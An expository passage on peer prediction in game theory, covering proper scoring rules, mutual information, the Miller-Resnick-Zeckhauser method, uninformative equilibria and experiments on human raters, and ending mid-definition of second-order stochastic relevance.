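# Peer prediction with an expert, and its extension to many reasoners

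## Paying for answers that nobody can check

Peer prediction is a family of methods in game theory for getting honest answers from people when nobody can check the answers. Each method pays a person according to how her answer relates to other people's answers. The name comes from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), the draft of an article published in 2005.

*Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) gives a typical case. Three friends, Alice, Bob and Chloe, watch a political debate. Someone wants to pay them for their honest opinions on who won, but a debate has no official result to check their answers against. A journal editor with three reviewers is in much the same position, and so is a teacher whose students grade each other's work, since the teacher wouldn't need the students'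 grades if the right ones were already known.

Miller and colleagues give two reasons why it may not be enough for the editor to simply ask. Forming an opinion takes time and effort, while the benefit goes to other people. Raters also like to be nice, or they fear retaliation for a harsh verdict.

An answer can be impossible to check for several reasons. A product's "quality" may not correspond to any objective outcome. Perhaps only a machine's owner knows how often it breaks down. An admissions committee member with a veto can make the outcome match her own low rating, so the outcome doesn't test the rating. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment schemes, adds the examples of a patient in a drug trial who reports side effects that only she felt, and an adviser who predicts the results of a policy that the government then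 drops. Payment is also a problem when an employee estimates the risk that her firm will go bankrupt, because she can't expect to collect if it does.

When the truth will eventually be known, it is better to base payments on it. Lehmann argues that honesty is then the best policy whatever other people do, whereas paying people by comparing their answers with their peers' allows them to collude. The truth doesn't have to be known for every question. A funder who will replicate one of ten studies, picked at random, can pay forecasters on that one study and still give them reason to be honest about all ten, provided they care only about their expected payment. Lehmann also finds the evidence that schemes work on real people without using the truth sparse and weak, mainly because participants cannot follow how their answers determine their pay, so the case for these schemes rests largely on theorems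 about ideal agents.

The obvious scheme pays two people when their answers match, but this can discourage honesty when the honest answer is unusual. Miller and colleagues describe an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose reputation is spotless. She still expects the next buyer to be happy, so a reward for agreement gives her a reason to hide her bad experience. In Lehmann's example, players label a picture of a lynx, and a player who recognises it as an Iberian lynx is more likely to match another player by typing "lynx". Better schemes need a rule for scoring forecasts and a measure of how much one person's answer reveals about another's.

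### A paper and three reviewers

Alice, Bob and Chloe each read a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each reaches the right verdict with probability 0.8. Their mistakes are independent given the truth, so among good papers, for example, Bob errs just as often when Alice errs as when she doesn't. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, Liu and Chen (2018) use the same kind of model, with error rates that may differ from person to person. They show that a verdict is worthless exactly when its two error rates (calling a good paper bad, and calling a bad one good) add up to 1, whereas in this example they add up to 0.4.

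A reviewer's signal is the verdict she privately reaches. A prior is a probability distribution over everyone's signals before anyone has seen one, and it is common if all the agents hold the same one. In the example, the prior gives a probability for each of the eight combinations of verdicts. All three reviewers see "good" with probability 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.26, and all three see "bad" with the same probability. Each of the six split combinations has probability 0.5 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.08.

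Once these eight numbers are known, the truth about the paper is no longer needed. This matters for cases like the debate, where there may be no fact about who won. In Schoenebeck and Yu's story, there are three criteria (description, argumentation and presentation), and each friend ignores a different one: Alice ignores presentation, Bob description and Chloe argumentation. Their opinions are related because any two of them share a criterion.

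An agent who learns something moves from the prior to a posterior by Bayes' rule: she strikes out the combinations that no longer fit and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. For forecasts of Bob's verdict this gives:

| What the forecaster knows | Calculation | Probability that Bob sees "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.26 + 3 × 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Alice saw "good" | (0.26 + 0.08) / 0.5 | 0.68 |
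| Alice and Chloe both saw "good" | 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.08) | 0.765 |
| Alice saw "good", Chloe "bad" | 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.08) | 0.5 |

The 0.68 is lower than each reviewer's accuracy of 0.8 because either Alice or Bob may be wrong about the paper. They agree only if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After two "good" verdicts, the paper is good with probability 0.94, but Bob would still misjudge a good paper one time in five, so no amount of further evidence could raise the forecast of his verdict above 0.8. When Alice and Chloe disagree, their verdicts cancel and the forecaster returns to her original forecast.

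A strategy is a rule, possibly random, that turns a signal into a report. Examples are honesty, "always say good", and "say the opposite of what you saw". A set of strategies, one for each agent, is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise her expected payment by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. It is strict if any such change would lower her expected payment. Strictness matters because if the editor pays everyone a flat fee, honesty is an equilibrium, but as Miller and colleagues note, so is every other way of answering.

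A strict equilibrium can still produce useless reports. If the editor pays the reviewers for matching answers, all three can earn the full payment by always saying "good" without reading the paper, and anyone who alone says otherwise loses money. Honesty is also an equilibrium in this example, where good and bad papers are equally likely, because each reviewer expects a colleague to share her verdict with probability 0.68. But if nine papers in ten were good, a reviewer who saw "bad" would still expect an honest Bob to say "good" with probability of about 0.62, so, like the eBay buyer, she would expect to earn more by lying.

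### Scoring a forecast

If Alice sees "good" and the editor asks her how likely Bob is to report "good" too, her honest answer is 0.68, assuming she expects Bob to be honest. The editor can check this forecast against Bob's report when it arrives, although he can't check her verdict on the paper.

A scoring rule is a payment S(p, ω) that depends on the forecast p, a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, and on the outcome ω that occurs. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes q can never expect a higher payment from announcing some other p than from announcing q. It is strictly proper if she always expects a lower payment from any other p. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to a 1950 article on weather forecasting by Brier, who was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not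 game.

The log score pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

S(p, ω) = ln p(ω)

If Alice announces a chance p of "good", her expected score is 0.68 ln p + 0.32 ln(1 − p). Its slope, 0.68/p − 0.32/(1 − p), is positive below p = 0.68, zero at 0.68 and negative above, so the honest forecast is the single best one. The same argument works for any other belief in place of 0.68.

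The quadratic score, or Brier score, is the other common choice:

S(p, ω) = 2p(ω) − Σ p(ω′)²

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes ω′. A forecaster who believes q and announces p loses, in expectation, the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions, which is zero only if p = q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, subtract 1 from this formula. Waghmare and Ziegel use a penalty instead of a reward: (p − y)² for a yes-or-no event, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The incentives are the same in all these versions.

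Not every sensible-looking rule is proper. The simplest idea of all is to pay the forecaster the probability she gave to what happened, without the logarithm, and Gneiting and Raftery show that this linear score rewards exaggeration. Alice's expected payments, when her true belief is 0.68, come out as follows:

| Chance of "good" that Alice announces | Log score | Brier score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
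| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.68 (honest) | −0.627 | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| 0.9 | −0.808 | 0.468 | 0.644 |
| 1 | −∞ | 0.360 | 0.680 |

Under the linear score she should claim to be certain.

The log score is never positive, so a forecaster paid by it alone would never earn anything. Miller and colleagues point out that the organiser can multiply a strictly proper rule by any positive number and add any constant without changing the incentives, so he can add a fee to the score. But a forecaster who gave probability zero to something that then happened scores minus infinity, whatever the fee. The log score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, while the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster spread the rest. This difference matters on a five-point scale, but not with two possible verdicts, because the remaining probability then all goes to the other verdict.

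### How much one verdict reveals about another

An outsider who knows only the prior assigns a probability of 0.5 to Bob reporting "good", so her log score is ln 0.5 = −0.693 whatever he reports. If she first sees Alice report "good", she raises that probability to 0.68. Her score is then higher by ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.307 if Bob says "good", and lower by 0.446 if he says "bad". These outcomes have probabilities 0.68 and 0.32, so she gains 0.066 on average. By symmetry, her average gain is the same if Alice reports "bad".

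This average gain is the mutual information between the two verdicts, a standard quantity in information theory. For two random variables X and Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x, y) ln [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

with the sum over all pairs of values. The fraction compares how often x and y occur together with how often they would do so if the variables were unrelated. Mutual information is zero if X and Y are independent and positive otherwise.

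A short calculation shows that the two quantities are equal. When the values are x and y, a forecaster of Y who learns x gains ln P(y | x) − ln P(y). Since P(y | x) = P(x, y)/P(x), this difference is the logarithm in the formula. Averaging it over all pairs gives I(X;Y).

Conditional mutual information, written I(X;Y | Z), measures how much information X adds about Y when a forecaster already knows Z. It is the mutual information of X and Y computed from the posterior for each value of Z, then averaged over Z. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that I(X;Y | Z) equals the expected log score of a forecast of Y from both X and Z, minus that of a forecast from Z alone.

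Alice can serve as the forecaster here. She has seen "good" and puts Bob's chance of "good" at 0.68. When she learns Chloe's verdict, her forecast rises to 0.765 if Chloe agrees with her, which has probability 0.68, and falls to 0.5 if Chloe disagrees. The expected gain in log score is 0.034, about half of what the outsider got from a first verdict, because Chloe's verdict partly repeats what Alice already knew. Most of the gain comes from disagreement, which improves the score by 0.069 on average, compared with 0.017 for agreement.

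Prior knowledge can increase a signal's value as well as reduce it. Suppose Alice and Chloe each toss a fair coin, and Bob's signal is whether the two coins match. Chloe's coin alone does not help predict Bob's signal, but someone who also knows how Alice's coin landed can predict it with certainty.

Now suppose Alice tosses a coin. On heads she reports her true verdict, and on tails she picks "good" or "bad" at random, so her report matches her verdict three times in four. A forecaster who knows this and sees her report "good" can give only a 0.59 probability that Bob's verdict is "good", compared with 0.68 if she always reported truthfully. The mutual information between her report and Bob's verdict drops from 0.066 to 0.016. If she always says "good", the mutual information is zero.

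The general law is the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Garbling a signal cannot raise the information it carries about anything else, because a forecaster who has Alice's true verdict could always garble it herself and forecast from the result. The true verdict is therefore at least as useful to her as the garbled one. Some changes lose no information. For example, if Alice always reports the opposite of what she saw, anyone who knows this can translate back, and the mutual information stays at 0.066.

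Kong and Schoenebeck built a general theory of honest reporting on this inequality. They treat every reporting strategy as a way of processing data, and honesty as the strategy that leaves the signal unchanged. Paying each reviewer the mutual information between her report and a colleague's would therefore give nobody a reason to lie. They concede some "wishful thinking" here, since mutual information is a property of a whole distribution and the editor sees only one report from each reviewer. But the editor can compute a gain in log score from two forecasts and one report, and if the forecasts are honest, the average gain equals the mutual information.

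Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the expected gain is mutual information, which is symmetric, so Alice's verdict improves a forecast of Bob's as much as Bob's improves a forecast of hers. Kong and Schoenebeck also consider the expected gain under other proper scoring rules. That gain is never negative, and it never rises when someone garbles the signal that the forecaster sees. But in general it is not symmetric, and it can rise when someone garbles the signal being forecast.

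### Expert, target and source

In the 2005 method the organiser makes the two forecasts. Schoenebeck and Yu give that job to one of the agents, which creates three roles. The target and the source each report a signal. The expert forecasts the target's report, then improves the forecast after the organiser shows her the source's report. With Alice as expert, Bob as target and Chloe as source, if Alice saw "good" and everyone is honest, her initial forecast is 0.68 and her improved forecast is 0.765 or 0.5, depending on Chloe's report. The expert need not know more than the others. Alice is a reviewer like Bob and Chloe, and the three can take turns in the roles.

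## The 2005 method, in which the designer makes the forecast

Miller and colleagues ask each rater for her signal and nothing else, and leave the forecasting to the designer. With Alice, Bob and Chloe reviewing a paper, the method works like this:

1. Before any report arrives, the editor computes from the prior how likely Bob is to report "good" after each verdict that Alice could give. When half of all papers are good, the answer is 0.68 after "good" and 0.32 after "bad".
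2. Alice and Bob report their verdicts without seeing each other's.
3. The editor takes the forecast that belongs to Alice's report, scores it against Bob's report with a strictly proper rule, and pays Alice the score.

Alice is the source, Bob is the target, and the editor acts as the expert. Miller and colleagues call Bob Alice's "reference rater". Bob also needs a reference rater, who could be Chloe, and Alice could be Chloe's.

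When half of all papers are good, this amounts to paying for agreement: Alice's log score is ln 0.68 = −0.386 if Bob's verdict matches hers and ln 0.32 = −1.139 if it doesn't. The two schemes part ways when one verdict is more common. Suppose nine papers in ten are good, the case in which a reward for agreement led a reviewer who saw "bad" to lie. The editor now gives Bob a 0.784 chance of reporting "good" if Alice says "good", and 0.615 if she says "bad". Her log scores are:

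| | Bob reports "good" | Bob reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports "good" | −0.244 | −1.532 |
| Alice reports "bad" | −0.486 | −0.956 |

If Alice saw "bad", she thinks Bob will report "good" with probability 0.615, so she expects a score of −0.666 for reporting "bad" and −0.739 for reporting "good". If she reports "bad", she scores higher when Bob disagrees with her than when he agrees, because the editor still forecasts that he is more likely to report "good".

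Miller and colleagues use a similar example. A product is of high or low quality with equal probability, and a buyer likes it with probability 0.85 if the quality is high and 0.45 if it is low. A buyer who dislikes it believes the next buyer will like it with probability 0.54. Under the log score, she expects −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies. Lying lowers her expected score because she is then scored on a forecast of 0.71, which she thinks is too high.

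### Why honesty is an equilibrium

Let g(b | a) be the probability that Bob's signal is b given that Alice's is a. Alice's signal is stochastically relevant for Bob's if each of her possible signals leads to a different forecast of Bob's signal. This means that for every pair of distinct signals a and a′, g(b | a) ≠ g(b | a′) for at least one b.

Assume that Bob is honest and that Alice has seen a. Her probabilities for Bob's report are then g(· | a). If she reports a′, the editor pays her S(g(· | a′), b) when Bob reports b, so she expects

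Σ g(b | a) S(g(· | a′), b)

with the sum over Bob's possible reports. This is the expected score of a forecaster who believes g(· | a) and announces g(· | a′). Since S is strictly proper, it is highest when the two forecasts coincide, and by stochastic relevance they coincide only if a′ = a. Honesty is therefore Alice's single best reply to an honest Bob. The same goes for every other rater, so honesty is a strict equilibrium.

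Alice doesn't have to calculate anything. She only has to trust the editor to turn her verdict into the forecast she would have made herself.

Stochastic relevance seldom fails by accident. Miller and colleagues show that two signals lead to the same forecast only if the prior's probabilities satisfy an exact equation, which almost no prior does. But a badly chosen rating scale can make it fail. If reviewers who like a paper pick four or five stars according to their mood, both ratings lead to the same forecast of the next reviewer's rating, so the payments give reviewers no reason to distinguish between them.

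### What the designer has to know

The proof assumes that Alice and the editor would make the same forecast. The designer must therefore know how common each type of product is and how likely each type is to produce each signal. The raters must share these beliefs, and their signals must be independent given the product's type.

An editor with the wrong prior can reward lies. Suppose he believes that half of all papers are good, while the reviewers know that nine in ten are. He forecasts that another reviewer will say "good" with probability 0.68 if a reviewer reports "good" and 0.32 if she reports "bad", and he scores her on that forecast. A reviewer who saw "bad" then expects a score of −0.850 if she is honest and −0.676 if she says "good".

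Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings, by counting how many products ended up with about 10% favourable ratings, how many with 20%, and so on. That suits a website with thousands of rated films, but not a new grant programme, where reviewers may start with different expectations. In that case, Miller and colleagues would also ask the reviewers for their priors, preferably before they see any proposals. The problem is harder when an economist on a mixed panel has a sense of how the computer scientists will receive a proposal. The designer's forecast leaves this knowledge out, so the economist may adjust her verdict to bring the forecast closer to her own. Lehmann thinks a designer is unlikely to know both the prior and how people update it in most real applications.

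The raters must also be risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their expected payment. If they aren't, the designer can pay in lottery tickets, so that a higher score means a better chance of a fixed prize. Raters must also have no side contracts, or private deals about what to report. Miller and colleagues don't list this among their assumptions, but they discuss collusion as a limitation and suggest choosing the reference raters at random after the reports are in.

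### Effort and finer signals

A reviewer could guess instead of doing the work of reading a paper. If Alice guesses "good" when half of all papers are good, the editor forecasts 0.68 for an event that she thinks has probability 0.5, and her expected score is −0.763. If she reads the paper and reports honestly, her expected score is −0.627. The gain is 0.136, and the editor can make it as large as he likes by multiplying all scores by a constant. If reading costs Alice the equivalent of $10, any multiplier above 73.7 makes it worthwhile for her.

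For instance, with a multiplier of 75 and a fixed fee of $85.46, she receives $56.53 if Bob agrees with her and nothing if he doesn't. Her expected payment is $38.44 if she reads and $28.27 if she guesses.

Miller and colleagues extend this to raters who choose how hard to work, measured by the number of observations they collect. More observations always raise a rater's expected score. If each observation raises it by less than the one before, the designer can find a multiplier that leads her to collect any number he wants, provided he knows how burdensome she finds collecting them. A larger multiplier can also outweigh a conflict of interest, such as a rater's friendship with a restaurant's owner, but it may lead raters to put in more effort than the reviews are worth.

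The method also works for continuous signals, with probability densities in place of probabilities. Miller and colleagues work out the case where quality and errors both follow normal distributions and raters can pay for more precise observations. The designer can get any precision he wants with either the log score or the Brier score. For the same precision, the variance of the payments is about a fifth lower with the log score, but a single payment under the log score can be arbitrarily low.

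Getting a coarse report, such as a number of stars, from a rater with a fine-grained impression is harder. Miller and colleagues solve this for products of two types, good and bad, when a higher signal is always stronger evidence of a good one. They divide the possible beliefs about the product, from 0 to 1, into equal intervals, let the rater report only which interval contains her belief, and use the Brier score. The rater then does best to pick the available forecast closest to her own, which is the one for her true interval. They leave open whether anything similar works with more than two types.

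*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows how badly other payment schemes can go wrong here. In its main example, each person's impression is the true quality plus an error of her own, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The designer pays for matching reports and asks people to say "high" if their impression is above 0.1. Someone whose impression is 0.11 sees only a 48% chance that her peer's is above 0.1, so she says "low". Others then have reason to raise their cut-off too, and it drifts upwards until everyone says "low". The paper also examines three more elaborate schemes, though not the 2005 method. Those schemes can sustain a cut-off, but in many cases only one, and its position depends on the distribution of impressions.

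### Everyone says "good"

Honesty is an equilibrium of the 2005 method, but so is always saying "good". Suppose that all three reviewers say "good" without opening the paper. The editor still treats their reports as honest, so he turns each "good" into a forecast that the next report will be "good" with probability 0.68, and it always is. Each reviewer therefore scores ln 0.68 = −0.386, while honest reviewers average −0.627. With the multiplier and fee above, each reviewer gets $56.53 for no work, while an honest one averages $38.44 before subtracting the $10 cost of reading the paper. A reviewer who alone said "bad" would score −1.139, so nobody can gain by deviating.

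This equilibrium is uninformative because the reports don't depend on the signals. Such an equilibrium can score worse than honesty. When nine papers in ten are good, for example, always saying "bad" scores −0.956. But Jurca and Faltings (2009) report in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* that with two possible signals and one reference report, some lying equilibrium pays more than the honest one, whatever the payments.

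In one example, customers review a plumber whom they expect to be good. The scheme pays $1.54 if two reviews are both positive, $2.62 if both are negative, and nothing if they differ. An honest customer averages about $1.40. If all the customers agree to post negative reviews regardless of the service, each gets $2.62 and the plumber loses his reputation.

Miller and colleagues have a partial answer. The designer can balance his budget by charging each rater an amount equal to the score of another rater, one whose score her report doesn't affect. The payments then add up to zero, so no collusion can raise everyone's pay. But raters can still gain by agreeing to skip the reading and always say "good", since they would each get zero and avoid the $10 cost that honest raters bear for the same average payment.

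### The trick-or-treat experiment

The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium people will play. Miller and colleagues had expected honesty to be the natural one, because raters can rarely talk to each other and many would rather not lie. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) with 1,988 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They used the kind of payment rules that Jurca and Faltings had developed, which includes the 2005 method as a special case.

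Workers played the role of children out on Halloween. The children visit a house of type A or B, with equal probability, and each secretly gets one sweet, either an M&M or a gummy bear. The probability of an M&M is 0.2 at house A and 0.7 at house B. A clown then asks each child which sweet she got and pays her according to her own answer and the others'. The same three or four players repeated this for 20 rounds, or 30 in one version. They couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier answers. Each worker received $1.00 plus her average payment per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50.

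Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules. In the first two, a player's pay depended on one other player's answer, as in the 2005 method, and in the last two it depended on the answers of all three other players.

| Rule | Pay per round if all are honest | Pay per round if all name the same sweet | Games that settled on an uninformative pattern | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
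| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | about 46% on M&M's | 5% at most |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 for either | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| 3 | about $0.90 | $0.80, and not an equilibrium | under 5%, with three players against one | none |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

Under the first rule, the share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end. Under the second, both sweets paid the same, and the players tended to settle on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Some said afterwards that they had chosen gummy bears for that reason. The third and fourth rules prevented this kind of coordination but didn't make people honest. More than half of the players under the third rule answered almost at random.

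In a fifth version, 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round. Two thirds were honest in every round, compared with about 15% under the first rule.

The results are strong evidence against the hope that people will settle on honesty unprompted, but the comparison with flat pay shows less than it seems to. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that telling the truth took no effort in this game. Lehmann adds that a flat fee gives nobody a reason to work at a harder question, and that the set-up made the system easy to game, with the same small groups playing many rounds. The people on flat pay also had no fellow players to coordinate with. Nobody told the other participants that honesty was an equilibrium, though a real surveyor would have every reason to do so. Little testing has followed. Lehmann describes one later study, on long-term forecasting, in which every group predicted worse than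 random guessing.

### Making honesty pay best

In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) set out to change the payments so that raters earn more in the honest equilibrium than in any other. They first identified the other equilibria. When there are two possible signals, raters' signals are positively correlated, and all raters share the same prior, the 2005 method has between seven and nine equilibria. Which ones exist depends only on a break-even point, which is the probability of a "good" report from the reference rater that would leave a rater indifferent between her two possible reports.

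Their example is a restaurant that satisfies between 40% and 80% of its customers, with every share in that range equally likely. The Brier score gives seven equilibria: honesty, always "good", always "bad", and four in which customers randomise. If the others are honest, a satisfied customer expects 0.530 from honesty and 0.524 from lying, and a dissatisfied one expects 0.509 and 0.503. Each customer therefore gains only 0.006 by being honest, but if everyone always says "good", each gets 0.715, which is about 0.19 more on average than when everyone is honest.

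Kong and colleagues change the method in two steps. First, they choose the scoring rule to fit the prior, so that raters earn more by reporting honestly than in any other equilibrium where reports still depend on signals. For some priors, the resulting rule pays 1 if two raters agree on the rarer verdict, somewhat less if they agree on the more common one, and nothing if they disagree.

The second step penalizes the equilibria in which everyone always gives the same answer. Each rater pays a penalty whenever all the other raters give identical reports. Her own report doesn't affect whether she pays, so the penalty changes neither her incentives nor the set of equilibria. But raters who always say "good" pay it every time, while honest raters pay it only when the other raters' signals all agree.

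That requires enough raters. Suppose there are three reviewers and half of all papers are good. A reviewer's average log score is then −1.139 + 0.754m, where m is the probability that two reports match. A penalty p for agreement between the other two reviewers lowers this average by pm. If p is below 0.754, always saying "good" (m = 1) still scores highest. If p is above 0.754, honesty (m = 0.68) scores lower than tossing coins (m = 0.5), which is also an equilibrium.

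With ten reviewers, the penalty can make honesty score higher than always saying "good". Nine honest reviewers all agree only 13% of the time, so a penalty of 0.3 lowers the score for honesty to −0.667 and the score for always saying "good" to −0.686. Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 raters are enough when the share of "good" signals could be anything from 50% to 90%.

They also have to exclude priors under which the two verdicts are equally common, as happens when half of all papers are good. If every reviewer then reports the opposite of what she saw, any two reports still match with probability 0.68, and everyone earns what honest reviewers would.

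Kong and colleagues' mechanism thus pays agents most in the honest equilibrium when signals take two values, but their designer relies on the prior even more than the original one did, because he computes both the scoring rule and the penalty from it. Schoenebeck and Yu want a mechanism that is both detail-free, meaning that the designer need not know the prior, and strongly truthful. In a strongly truthful mechanism, honesty is a strict equilibrium, and the agents' total payment is higher under honesty than in any other equilibrium, except those in which they consistently swap the names of the signals. The exception is unavoidable, because a designer who doesn't know which verdict to expect more often cannot tell a swapped "good" from an honest one.

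## What the expert does and what must be assumed

The designer of the 2005 method needs the prior only to turn a reviewer's verdict into a forecast of the next verdict. The theory assumes that the reviewers also know the prior, so he could ask them for the forecasts instead. He would then have to give them an incentive to forecast honestly, and he would still have to learn their verdicts.

Miller and colleagues had suggested asking raters for their priors. In 2012, *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, by Witkowski and Parkes, showed that this doesn't work if raters state their priors and signals at the same time. Suppose a camera model is good with probability 0.7, and a buyer is happy with probability 0.8 if the model is good and 0.1 if it is bad. A disappointed buyer thinks the next buyer has a 0.34 chance of being happy. But a happy buyer who had thought the model only 6% likely to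 be good would make the same forecast. The disappointed buyer can therefore report a 6% prior and a happy experience without changing her score, because the designer would derive the same forecast from either report.

### Asking before and after

Witkowski and Parkes solve this by asking in the right order. When the buyer orders the camera, the website asks how likely another buyer is to be happy with it, and she says 0.59. Once she has used it, the website asks again, and she says 0.34. Her forecast has fallen, so the designer infers that she was disappointed. He scores both forecasts with a strictly proper rule against the experience of another buyer, which he infers in the same way. If each Brier score runs from 0 to 1, she earns 1.40 in total if the other buyer was happy and 1.54 if he wasn't. (The paper gives 1.54 for the happy buyer, which is a slip.)

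The designer scores a buyer's two forecasts separately, and the signal inferred from them affects only another buyer's pay. So if the other buyer is honest, she does best to state both beliefs truthfully. Witkowski and Parkes prove that truthful reporting is a strict equilibrium even if every buyer has her own prior and knows nothing about anyone else's. Each buyer only has to think that there are at least two possible qualities, that they differ in how often they please people, and that each can produce both good and bad experiences.

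The method handles only two signals, because a forecast can only go up or down. It also requires the designer to reach people before they have their experience, which is easy for a hotel booking but hard for an opinion that someone already holds.

In a second version, the buyer gives a forecast beforehand and afterwards says only whether she was happy. The designer moves her forecast up or down by a preset amount and scores the shifted forecast. This is less work for her, but the designer must know a lower bound on how far an experience moves anyone's forecast. If he moves the forecasts too far, a buyer may do better by giving the same answer whatever happened.

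### Passing a report to someone else

Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, drop the question that comes before the experience. They have each agent update on another agent's report instead. With three reviewers, the method works as follows:

1. All three report their verdicts.
2. The editor arranges them in a circle at random and shows each reviewer the verdict of the one before her.
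3. Each reviewer forecasts the verdict of the remaining reviewer.
4. The editor pays each reviewer the score of her own forecast, plus the score of the forecast that the next reviewer made after seeing her verdict.

The second payment is meant to make the verdicts honest. Zhang (2013) explains in his undergraduate thesis, *Beyond the Bayesian Truth Serum*, that if the editor scored only a reviewer's own forecast, her verdict would not affect her pay, so she would have no reason either to lie or to be honest. When her pay also depends on a forecast that another reviewer bases on her verdict, she wants that forecast to be good.

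Zhang and Chen prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium with three or more agents, any finite number of signals and any strictly proper scoring rule. The agents must share a prior, but the designer needn't know it. Forecasting becomes burdensome in larger groups because each agent must give a joint distribution over the reports of everyone except herself and the agent whose report she saw.

This method doesn't remove the bad equilibria of the 2005 method. Under the log score, honest reviewers in the paper example score −1.186 each on average. If they all say "good" and forecast "good" with certainty, each scores zero, the maximum.

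### The expert's two forecasts

Schoenebeck and Yu build on Zhang and Chen's method, but have a single expert, Alice, make both the initial and the improved forecast. Bob and Chloe report their verdicts first. The editor then tosses a coin to decide which of them is the target and which is the source, and tells Alice before she makes her initial forecast. After her improved forecast, he pays her the sum of the two forecasts' log scores.

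The initial forecast gives the editor a baseline for measuring how much Chloe's report helped, and he uses it to set the payments to Bob and Chloe. If Alice saw "good" and everyone is honest, her own payment works out like this:

| Chloe reports | Bob reports | Probability | Score of initial forecast | Score of improved forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | "good" | 0.52 | −0.386 | −0.268 | −0.654 |
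| "good" | "bad" | 0.16 | −1.139 | −1.447 | −2.586 |
| "bad" | "good" | 0.16 | −0.386 | −0.693 | −1.079 |
| "bad" | "bad" | 0.16 | −1.139 | −0.693 | −1.833 |

Her average is −1.220, before any fee.

To see why both forecasts are honest, write a for Alice's signal, c for Chloe's report, Q for the initial forecast and Q⁺ for the improved one. If Bob is honest, Alice expects the initial forecast to earn

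Σ P(b | a) ln Q(b)

with the sum over Bob's possible reports b. The log score is strictly proper, so her single best choice is Q = P(· | a). If Chloe is honest too, Alice can treat c as Chloe's true signal, and she expects the improved forecast to earn

Σ P(b | a, c) ln Q⁺(b)

which is highest only at Q⁺ = P(· | a, c). She can't gain on one forecast by spoiling the other, because Bob and Chloe have already handed in their reports and each forecast enters only its own score.

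The editor pays her the sum of the scores because paying her for the improvement between them would reward a terrible initial forecast. For example, she could raise her expected improvement from 0.034 to about 2.5 by giving "good" a chance of 0.01 at first.

The incentive to think about Chloe's report is weak in this example. An expert who ignores it and repeats 0.68 loses only 0.034 on average. If the expert values the effort of working out her second forecast at a dollar, the editor must multiply the scores by about 30 to make that effort worthwhile.

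### A shared prior, Bayesian reasoning and risk neutrality

Schoenebeck and Yu assume that all three agents hold the same prior. Alice's honesty doesn't depend on this, because a proper scoring rule rewards her for stating whatever she believes. Chloe's honesty does, because she has to predict what Alice will do with her report. Suppose Chloe thinks that nine papers in ten are good, knows that Alice thinks only half are, and is paid according to the log score of Alice's improved forecast. If Chloe saw "bad", she expects that score to be −0.718 if she is honest and −0.620 if she says "good", because the lie offsets what she sees as Alice's excessive pessimism.

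The agents must also update by Bayes' rule and expect the others to do so. If Alice ignores what she is shown, Chloe's report changes nothing and Chloe may as well guess. People may instead learn by trial and error, in which case a proof about Bayesian agents doesn't establish what they will do. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* studies such learning in a different kind of scheme, where the same agents answer many similar questions. It shows that agents whose learning method has "no regret" (in the long run they do about as well as with the best fixed strategy) need not end up truthful.

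Risk neutrality matters because a proper rule ensures only that honesty maximises the average payment. Suppose the editor asks Alice for the initial forecast alone and pays her $3 plus her log score, and her satisfaction grows with the square root of the money. Although she believes 0.68, her best forecast is about 0.65, because the lower number narrows the gap between her good and bad outcomes. Zhang points out that a designer who knew how each agent valued money could adjust the payments to correct for this. A designer who doesn't know can pay in lottery tickets, as in the 2005 method.

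### Full support

A prior has full support if every combination of signals has positive probability. In the paper example the rarest combinations have probability 0.08, so the condition holds.

Without it, Alice could face a report that she considers impossible. If Chloe never sees "bad" when Alice sees "good", but reports "bad" anyway, Alice can't use Bayes' rule to work out her forecast. Zhang and Chen allow such priors by having the forecaster ignore an impossible report and rely on her own signal. Also, if the prior implies that Bob always says "good" when Alice and Chloe do, an honest Alice will forecast "good" with certainty, and under the log score she will suffer an infinite loss if Bob says "bad" even once by mistake.

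### Second-order stochastic relevance

The source has a reason to be honest only if her report can change the expert's forecast. The 2005 method needed stochastic relevance for the same reason. Here the expert has already seen a signal of her own, so the condition must account for that signal.

With Alice as expert, Bob as target and Chloe as source, the prior is second-order stochastically relevant if for any two different signals c and c′ of Chloe's there is at least one signal a of Alice's such that

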